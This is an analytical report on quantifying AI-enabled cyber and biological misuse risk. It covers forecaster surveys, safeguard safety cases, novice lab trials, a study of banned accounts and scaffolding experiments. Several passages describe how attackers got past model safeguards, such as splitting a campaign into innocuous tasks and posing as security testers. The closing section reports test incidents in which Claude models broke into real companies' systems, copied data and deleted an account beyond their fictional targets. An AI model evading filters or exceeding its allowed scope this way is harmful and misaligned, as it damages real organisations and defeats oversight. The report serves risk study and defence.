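Halstead and Righetti ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute to check their numbers. They invited 33 people, who were either cybersecurity experts they could easily reach or "superforecasters", people who had scored highly in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. Only four experts and 13 superforecasters answered the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026. Participants read a 16-page summary of the research that left out Halstead and Righetti's estimates, and they could not discuss their answers. Some of the experts had commented on drafts.

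The next table applies the baseline calculation to the second wave's median answers. With so few experts, one person's answer can change a median substantially.

| Chance of an attack in a year | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | 0.007% | 0% | 0.03% |
| OC3 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| OC4 | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| OC5 | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| Any class | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |

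The experts' and superforecasters' totals differ by a factor of only 1.5, but they come mostly from different attackers. Most of the experts' total comes from the top states, because the median expert put those states' willingness at 35%, while the median superforecaster put it at 5%. The superforecasters' total comes mainly from capable states and from teams of ten, such as criminal gangs. The superforecasters gave such a team a 25% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while the experts gave it 1%. The two groups would therefore disagree about whether to spend money on deterring governments or policing gangs.

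Halstead and Righetti's total is lower mainly because they think organised groups are much less willing to attack. The three sets of capability estimates are closer, partly because Halstead and Righetti moved theirs towards the survey's where the evidence was ambiguous.

The historical record best fits the authors' total of 4.2% a year. They list no data-damaging worm that cost at least $1 billion between 2018 and 2025. If the yearly chance had been 38% throughout, the probability of eight years without one would have been only about 2%. At 26% it would have been about 9%, and at 4.2% about 71%. This check is rough, since both defences and intentions changed over those years.

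In the first wave, participants also estimated the overall risk directly, without going through the factors. Under the uplift condition, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, 3.5 times the baseline. The median superforecaster said 15%, three times the baseline. The implied baselines, about 12% and 5%, are well below the 38% and 26% in the table. The gap exists partly because the table also includes worms that cause less than $10 billion of damage, and because fewer experts answered the second wave.

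The direct answers also suggest that respondents expected AI to help with more than exploits. The median expert gave lone professionals a 0% chance of completing the rest of a worm, so if AI supplied only the exploit, the formula would add nothing for them, however many were willing. A 3.5-fold increase makes sense only if AI also helps with the remaining work or makes stronger groups more dangerous, and several participants mentioned gains for stronger groups.

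Participants also directly estimated the yearly damage from all such worms, not only the first major one. The median expert's estimate rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion with uplift, and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the baselines implausibly high, because past attacks imply only about $1 billion a year. Very small probabilities may explain much of the excess. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected yearly loss. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance by judgement, so the ratio between the estimates with and without uplift is probably more informative than either total.

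### Restricted release and early access for defenders

These estimates assume a model that anyone can download. The survey also asked about two alternatives. In the first, the developer would keep the model on its own servers, train it to refuse dangerous requests and protect it against attempts to bypass the refusals. In the second, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted organisations of security researchers would use an unrestricted version for four months, to give defenders a head start, before the developer published the model for everyone. Both policies lowered the median estimates of the chance of a $10 billion attack, though some respondents expected little effect.

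Respondents expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled attackers, since stronger groups could get around the refusals. This limitation matters less for worms than for many other attacks, because the least skilled attackers are also the most willing to release one. But some respondents feared that a capable group would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell elite exploits as a service, so that people willing to attack would no longer need the skill themselves.

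The main doubt about early access was whether four months is long enough. Defenders have to find the flaws and write the fixes, and then users have to install them. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a fix. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of common software now do so within two weeks to three months. At the slow end of that range, a four-month head start leaves about one month for finding and fixing the flaws. Some respondents also objected that publishing the model afterwards would let attackers keep searching for new flaws indefinitely.

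### Forecasts that Claude Mythos overtook

In the first wave, respondents also predicted when AI would meet the uplift condition. The report's summary gives medians of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, although a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. In early 2026, models could find many software flaws but were still poor at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser.

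Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, produced 181 exploits for the same Firefox flaws. It also wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the fix's release. It developed an attack against FreeBSD, an operating system used on some servers, that needed no action from a user and gave complete control of the machine. That exploit falls short of the "elite" definition only because too few machines run FreeBSD.

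The uplift condition also depends on who can use the skill. It concerns lone hackers working for three months, whereas expert teams with very large computing budgets obtained the Mythos results. No published study has tested such hackers. Halstead and Righetti cannot rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet the condition, and they conclude that the survey's forecasts now look conservative. AI models could write powerful exploits years earlier than most respondents expected, but access to that ability was restricted.

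Anthropic first gave about 150 vetted organisations of defenders early access to Mythos, but without a plan to publish the model after four months. It then released Fable, a version with strong safeguards against cyberattacks, but temporarily suspended it for all users after a US export-control directive in June 2026. In November, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 generally available and let cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. The estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year therefore does not describe the risk from these releases. It would apply more directly if someone stole the unrestricted model or published one with similar abilities.

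## Developers' safeguards as a measured defence

Restricting a model lowers the risk only as far as the restrictions are hard to bypass, so a risk estimate needs a measure of that difficulty. The cyber risk models in Murray, Quarks and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) have no such measure, because every attacker in them has unrestricted access. Biological misuse is a better case to study because researchers have proposed a way to measure safeguards against it, and forecasters have estimated those safeguards' effect.

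Someone who wants an AI model's help in making a biological weapon meets two kinds of defence. The developer's safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account bans, limit access to the model's help. Other defences stop the attack itself, whether or not the attacker used AI. The main example is screening by companies that make DNA to order. The US think tank IFP points out that these companies can check both what is being ordered and who is ordering it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes model safeguards and DNA screening as two choke points, neither sufficient alone.

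Model refusals and DNA screening act on different factors of the risk. Even perfect refusals remove only the uplift from the model. DNA screening can reduce the risk below the baseline, because it also stops people who never used a model.

### From testers' hours to yearly risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could measure the first defence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The one in this paper concerns an imaginary developer whose assistant, without safeguards, would give real help to novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

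The developer first needs a set of requests that represent the help such a novice would want. Paid testers then try to get the protected assistant to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unprotected assistant's. Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent. Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer measures them separately. Testers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

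To turn this time into a risk, the developer needs other inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Experts' estimate |
| Damage per success | Experts' estimate |
| How long novices keep trying | Experts' estimate |
| Chance of success after a given time, without AI | Experts' estimate |
| The same, with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Requests per day to the unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
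| Time needed to get past the safeguards | The testers' curves |

An attempt means more than two weeks of work. In each situation,

yearly risk = attempts × damage × average chance of success

The average chance of success over all the lengths of time that novices might keep trying is ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where p(t) is the chance of success after time t and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. Clymer and colleagues' printed formula for the risk without AI uses the unprotected assistant's curve, evidently by mistake, instead of the curve without AI.

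Safeguards enter as a delay. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with the unprotected assistant. Getting past the safeguards for those requests adds E(r) days, after which the novice has the same chance of success:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten people try each year, a success causes $10 billion of damage, and safeguards double the time needed to make the same progress.

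| Gives up after | People | Success without AI | With unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 6 months | 3 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 12 months | 1 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Expected damage a year | | $25 million | $170 million | $41 million |

Ten people still start, but the safeguards slow them down, so more of them give up before they succeed. Someone who gives up after six months with safeguards has made only as much progress as someone without them would make in three, which is why 0.05% appears in both columns. The uplift falls from $145 million to $16 million.

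This result depends heavily on the shape of the success curve. In the example, the chance of success rises at least fourfold when the time doubles. If the chance only doubled, the same safeguards would halve the risk instead of cutting it by three quarters. The testers' work gives no information about that shape, which experts estimate using their judgement.

Taken literally, the formula can also overrate safeguards. If getting past them takes long enough, the chance of success with the assistant falls below the chance without it, and the uplift becomes negative. A real novice who was making no progress with the assistant could go back to a search engine, so an analyst should use the higher of the two chances.

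Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can set each one so that the estimate errs on the high side. One assumption is that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. This leaves out people who would never have tried without AI, and that kind of change in willingness mattered a great deal for worms. A cautious developer would have to allow for these people by raising the assumed number of attempts.

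### When safeguards fail after release

Many more people look for weaknesses once a model is public, and one of them may publish a method that works on every request. In the safety case, the developer therefore keeps testing after release. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still had months of other work to do. A one-month response would be fast enough in that case. The one-month figure is arbitrary, however, and the argument fails for harms that someone could cause within days or with only a few answers from the model.

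### Forecasts that combine both defences

Defences outside the model fit into the same formula, since they lower either the damage or the chance of success. But the safety case has no real values for any of its inputs. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) instead had people estimate the total risk directly. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, they asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028.

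| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both defences | 0.4% |

In the last row, developers must keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect those models against attempts to bypass refusals, and DNA companies must screen customers and orders. Together these measures remove about nine tenths of the increase in the median. The published summary gives no separate figure for each defence, so a government could not use it to choose between them.

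The two defences may also fail together. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert on a test of evading DNA screening. Someone who got past a model's safeguards might therefore also be more likely to evade DNA screening. Multiplying the separate failure rates would then understate the risk, as it did for the reactor's two pumps.

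The middle rows of the table are hard to reconcile. The median risk estimate rose slightly more if a model scored highly on a test than if half of non-experts could make a virus, although the score is only a proxy for that kind of ability. Respondents may have assumed that a model with such a score would help experts too. The median respondent expected a model to reach that score after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A trial that summer gave novices access to o3 and other leading models, and its results were much less alarming, so the risk had not necessarily risen to 1.5%.

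### What trials with novices measure

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models. Over eight weeks they worked alone in a laboratory on harmless tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

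The trial helps estimate the chance of success without safeguards, because the models ran without the filters that block dangerous biology. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, it measures one point on each of two curves, one with the unprotected assistant and one without it, after 39 four-hour sessions. It did not test how hard the safeguards are to get past. The researchers also supplied the materials, so the results leave out the stage at which DNA screening would apply.

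So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most procedures and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The time saved matters for a model like Clymer and colleagues', in which whether people give up depends on how long the work takes.

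Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on subject experts for the other inputs. After respondents saw the results, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

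Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would imply if 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median outbreak risk rose only to 0.7%, roughly a doubling, although the laboratory success rate was five times higher with AI. The smaller increase in risk is reasonable because an attacker must also want to attack, obtain materials and release the virus. The estimate also includes accidental releases, and helping novices would hardly affect those.

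The trial's result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. Bad advice may therefore have caused some of the failures that seemed to come from a lack of practical skill. Only another trial can measure whether novices are able to use the more accurate advice. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), tested the same factor, but with ten participants it was too small to be conclusive.

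AI has helped novices much more with work on paper or on a computer than with laboratory work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both results apply to the planning steps of an attack. Multiplying an attack's overall chance of success by four or five would assume that AI improves laboratory work just as much, which Hong and colleagues' results make unlikely for 2025 models.

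In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. This suggests that the delay E(r) was short for many such questions. The evidence is self-reported, and it is weaker for the most dangerous requests, which developers guard more closely.

### Whom the safeguards stop

Safeguards may stop mainly the less skilled, as with worms. Clymer and colleagues limit their calculation to novices, so the developer must show separately that AI adds no serious risk through anyone else. That is becoming harder to show. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents let experts test many more designs than before. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The users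 were scientists, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*. Their requests are harder to filter than a novice's because legitimate researchers ask similar questions.

The value of stopping novices depends on how much of the risk comes from them. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI lets another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, and the total depends as much on that average as on the probabilities.

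Another objection is that novices would fail in the laboratory anyway. The low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial lend this some support, but more than half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is a poor basis for security.

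### When anyone can download the model

Filters, identity checks, account bans and quick repairs run on the developer's servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without these safeguards. The model may still refuse dangerous requests, but whoever runs it can retrain it to comply. For a capable user, E(r) then falls towards zero and the protected curve approaches the unprotected one, although the release does not change the model's abilities.

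Reflection AI, a US developer, published such a model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests. Among the 13 open models compared, only one refused more, and ten refused 35.9% or fewer. These refusal rates are for the models as published, before anyone alters them.

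Reflection bases its case for release on marginal risk, arguing that Beam adds nothing material to what people can already do with other open models. To test this, Reflection asked 20 people without scientific training to spend five hours planning the reconstruction of a past pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The mean score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, and one Kimi K3 user accounted for about 85% of that group's points.

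Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores are some reassurance, but nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the trial cannot measure how much either model helps compared with having no AI. It gives only a very rough estimate of the difference between the two models. Five hours is also far less than the two weeks that Clymer and colleagues require for a serious attempt.

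Comparing each release with existing open models makes sense for a single decision, since withholding Beam would not remove Kimi K3. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 10% over the last, none would look important, but the risk would end up 2.6 times as high as it started. Comparing each release with a world without AI would show this increase.

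Publishing weights is also hard to undo. Luca Righetti, who helped run the 2025 laboratory trial, proposes in a post for the research group METR (2026) running such trials about twice a year, because developers release models faster than anyone can run a trial. Developers could release a model first and tighten its safeguards later if a trial found a problem. Righetti notes that this works only for reversible releases.

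Supporters of open release reply that outsiders can inspect open models and find their flaws, and that wide access can strengthen society's defences. The second benefit would enter the formula as a lower chance of success or less damage per attack, and an analyst would have to estimate it and weigh it against the lost delay. Defence would also depend more on DNA screening, and the last row of the forecasters' table would no longer apply, because it assumes that the most advanced models stay closed.

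### Testers and real attackers

The delay E(r) is measured using testers, who have some advantages over real attackers and some disadvantages. In the setup Clymer and colleagues describe, testers have experience in getting past safeguards, may answer the easiest requests first, and learn their score after each submission. A novice attacker has none of these advantages, so the measured delay should be too short, which makes the estimated risk too high.

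Other differences between testers and real attackers make the measured delay too long. Real attackers can break the law, may have months to spend, and can copy a method once one of them finds it. If one tester in twenty succeeds within a week and a real user would post the method online, the other nineteen testers' hours are little evidence of how long the safeguards would delay attackers. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers search for published methods and buy them on a novice's budget, and ask experts to adjust for illegal methods.

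Testers also need a reason to try hard, because a developer that wants to release its model benefits when they fail. Clymer and colleagues would pay bonuses for success, drop contractors who do much worse than the others, and hire nobody who owns shares in the company. Even good incentives cannot guarantee that testers stay ahead of attackers, because a stronger attacker can change the result completely, as in the coding tests described earlier.

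A developer could respond by making every input more pessimistic. Clymer and colleagues warn that this can go too far, because constant false alarms burden developers and lead people to ignore the estimate.

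## What 832 banned accounts show about scaffolding and skill

A company that runs a model on its own servers can study real attackers, at least those it catches, while testers can only imitate them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It concludes that an attacker's technical skill has become a poor guide to how dangerous they are, and that the scaffolding they build around the model will matter more. The account data support the first conclusion less firmly than the headline numbers suggest. The second rests mainly on one espionage campaign, but separate experiments support it.

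### From account records to a score

Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that SaferAI used for its attack steps. They counted 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The average is 16.7 actions per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so an "action" is probably one technique used by one account, however many times the account used it. The total therefore doesn't measure the number of attacks.

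Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 560 used it to write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement between a victim's machines. SaferAI assumes in its models that every attacker uses the best available AI wherever it helps. If that 6.5% share is typical of attackers, an analyst should apply the AI-assisted success rate for lateral movement to only a small share of them. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic cannot see what these users did with other companies' models.

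Each account also received a score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts. Guru and colleagues give the weights:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model can contribute to the harm, and how far the interface lets the user automate it |
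| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here means the model's contribution. The score does not measure how well victims defend themselves, although every loss estimate in the earlier cases depends on that.

### Why Anthropic adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues describe two worrying cases that multiplying the factors would hide, because one factor would be zero. In the first, an inexperienced user with no malicious intent experiments with a coding tool and produces a working exploit that could spread by itself. In the second, someone who clearly means harm builds working malware, but investigators find no victim. Anthropic wants to notice both users early.

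Two hypothetical accounts show the difference. Account A has built capable malware but has no known victim. Account B steals passwords from small websites and earns 40% of the available points in each part. Before multiplying the parts, the analyst divides each one by its maximum.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Threat (of 35) | 30 | 14 |
| Vulnerability (of 35) | 28 | 14 |
| Impact (of 30) | 0 | 12 |
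| Sum | 58 | 40 |
| Product, as a percentage of the maximum | 0% | 6.4% |

An investigator who reads the files in order of the sum opens A first, but one who uses the product opens it last, along with every harmless account. The product is also unstable. If a minor victim turns up and A's impact rises from 0 to 3 points, the sum rises only from 58 to 61, but the product jumps from 0% to 6.9% and A overtakes B.

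This is a good reason to add rather than multiply when deciding which accounts to look at first. It is a weaker argument against multiplication in general, because the zero comes from treating "no victim found" as "no damage possible". An analyst estimating loss would instead enter a probability that A will use the malware and a range for the damage. A missing motive would not make the result of a FAIR analysis zero either, because FAIR does not require a threat agent to intend harm.

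The sum cannot replace such an estimate. Suppose A has a 2% chance of ever using the malware, which would then cause $5 million of damage, while B's thefts will cost about $300,000. A's expected loss is $100,000, a third of B's, although A has the higher score. A score of 80 also doesn't mean twice the danger of 40, and adding up the scores of all 832 accounts would not give a total risk. Guru and colleagues accept this limit and describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, not predictions of whether an attack will succeed.

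### Rising scores and the weak link with skill

The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts inside a network, became 8.9% more common, and phishing became 8.6% less common. Guru and colleagues interpret this as attackers using AI deeper in their operations.

Better detection may explain some of the rise, as they acknowledge, and in principle it could explain all of it. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk accounts were active in each half-year. If Anthropic first caught 20% of the low-risk accounts and 10% of the higher-risk ones, it would have 200 and 100, and 33% of its sample would be higher-risk. If it then caught 16% and 20%, it would have 160 and 200, and the share would rise to 56% with no change among the attackers. These detection rates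 are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the real ones.

To test whether skill predicts danger, Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score and compared it with what was left. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. That gap might have been much larger without a model that knows the techniques.

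That explanation is plausible, but the correlation alone does not establish it. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tools, and an expert who writes short, careless requests may look like a beginner. Such errors push a correlation towards zero. There is also no comparable sample from before attackers had AI, so the link between skill and danger may have been just as weak then.

Lateral movement was the one strong marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The gap is partly a result of the scoring method, because someone working inside a live network is likely to earn more points for impact than someone writing malware at home.

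### Which attackers are missing

The study includes only Claude accounts whose misuse Anthropic detected and whose records were detailed enough to match to ATT&CK. It therefore misses attackers who ran downloadable models on their own machines and those who disguised their work well enough to avoid detection. The 832 accounts may also represent fewer than 832 attackers, since one group can open several accounts.

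This selection can distort the link between skill and danger as well as the totals. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who misuse a model, 200 are skilled. Half of the skilled users cause serious harm (100 people), and so does one in eight of the unskilled users (another 100). Skilled users are therefore four times as likely to cause serious harm. But if a company notices only people who are skilled or seriously harmful, its sample contains all 200 skilled users, half of them harmful, and 100 unskilled users, all of them harmful. An analyst with only this sample would conclude that skilled users are the safer group.

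Real detection is less extreme, but the example shows why an analyst should not apply the 0.28 to attackers in general. The study also has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI, so it cannot measure uplift. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that can, in which half of 157 participants attempted hacking tasks with AI tools and half without.

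### An espionage campaign with ordinary techniques

The attacker Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the study's maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, across 13 tactics. But dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002 as a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Nearly all of its hacking tools were standard open-source programs, but the group built its own scaffolding to connect them to Claude Code. The scaffolding divided each operation into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude, kept track of what they found and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Anthropic estimates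 that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit. A human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. One person could therefore supervise several intrusions at once. In SaferAI's formula, the scaffolding raised the number of attempts per actor, the factor that SaferAI's simulated experts expected AI to change little.

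The scaffolding also made filters that judged one request at a time less effective, because each small task looked legitimate by itself. The operators reinforced that impression by telling Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. However, the sustained activity eventually exposed the group.

It did less to raise the chance that an attack succeeds. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

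None of these effects appears in a list of techniques. ATT&CK has an entry for stealing credentials and another for moving between machines, but none for software that decides by itself to do one after the other. Guru and colleagues want new categories for this and are discussing them with MITRE.

They also attribute the maximum score to the scaffolding, which is harder to accept. The score does not measure scaffolding separately, and a state-sponsored group that broke into government systems would earn many points for intent and impact whatever methods it used. GTG-1002 was also well resourced and professionally run, so it does not show that AI can make an unskilled attacker dangerous. The evidence that scaffolding matters comes from how the operation worked, but one campaign cannot show how large the effect is.

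### Experiments that hold the model fixed

Researchers can measure that effect by giving one model different scaffolding. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines and had Claude Sonnet 4 attack each one five times. With a command line and an expert's prompt, the model reached at least one important machine or database in 3 of the 40 networks. With Incalmo, the scaffolding the paper is named after, it did so in 37.

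Incalmo lets the model choose among five high-level tasks, such as "infect this machine" or "scan this network", and ordinary software written by experts carries out the chosen task. When the researchers removed the high-level tasks and left only 19 smaller commands, none of the ten models succeeded in any of the ten networks used for this comparison. In another test, they replaced the expert-written software for all five tasks with copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the attacks failed in all three networks tested. Much of the skill was therefore in the scaffolding, and an unskilled attacker could benefit from it only because experts had written it.

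These networks were easier to attack than real ones because nobody was defending them and every flaw was already public. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the research, notes that the team built some of the tools with these test scenarios in mind.

The choice of scaffold makes less difference when all the options are reasonably good. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in three general-purpose coding agents on 104 web-hacking tasks. On the first pass it solved 70 tasks in Codex, 58 in Pi and 57 in OpenCode. Each agent had a spending limit of $0.75 per task, but Codex cost about 2.3 times as much per pass, so some of its lead may come from extra computation.

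More computation can raise the success rate without any change to the model or scaffolding. The UK's AI Security Institute let models read and write up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10, which even an OC1 hobbyist could afford. Attackers can also use computation to improve their tools before an attack. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight hours on a single high-end chip improved an agent's performance on a set of hacking puzzles for students by more than 40%, without help from a stronger model.

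A risk estimate therefore has to specify the scaffolding and the budget along with the model. The experiments show that scaffolding is not a fixed multiplier. Going from 3 networks to 37 is a twelvefold gain, which is impossible for a model that already succeeds a fifth of the time. Better models can also make a particular scaffolding less necessary. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could attack a minority of the test networks with standard tools alone.

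But the benefit need not shrink as models improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three kinds of scaffolding on general office-style tasks that did not involve hacking. On the harder tasks, the strongest of the three Anthropic models showed the largest gap between kinds of scaffolding, up to 28 percentage points. The weakest scaffolding also had different tools, so the gap does not reflect scaffolding design alone.

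An analyst can handle this by estimating the success rate for each combination of model and scaffolding, and the share of attackers who have each combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks succeed 6% of the time with simple scaffolding and 30% of the time with advanced scaffolding. With the same model, the average success rate rises from 8.4% if a tenth of attackers have advanced scaffolding to 18% if half of them do.

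That share is probably growing. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the investigators studied, including lone individuals, and free software such as PentAGI reproduces much of the scaffolding. In one criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show that the scaffolding has spread but not what share of attackers use it.

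## When the AI system causes harm without an attacker

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which, unlike the cases so far, nobody wanted to do harm. During tests of their hacking skill, its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems, although the testers had asked for attacks on fictional targets.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes seven test runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of work. In each test, the model had to break into a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built the tests, and Anthropic ran them without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which would have blocked the exercise. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

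| Model | What came before | Harm outside the test | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to crack its target, then found a real company with almost the same name | It copied user data and, in the worst run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach its target through a public software repository | Fifteen outside machines ran its harmful code, and it entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
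| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | It broke into one outside system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It made its own target unreachable by accident | It took control of an outside machine and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |

Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 test runs and missed the Opus 4.6 incident. In a second review, it covered about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious.

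### What each part of the system contributed

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened without the open network. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open network to a misunderstanding with Irregular that neither company noticed until July. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes separate tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

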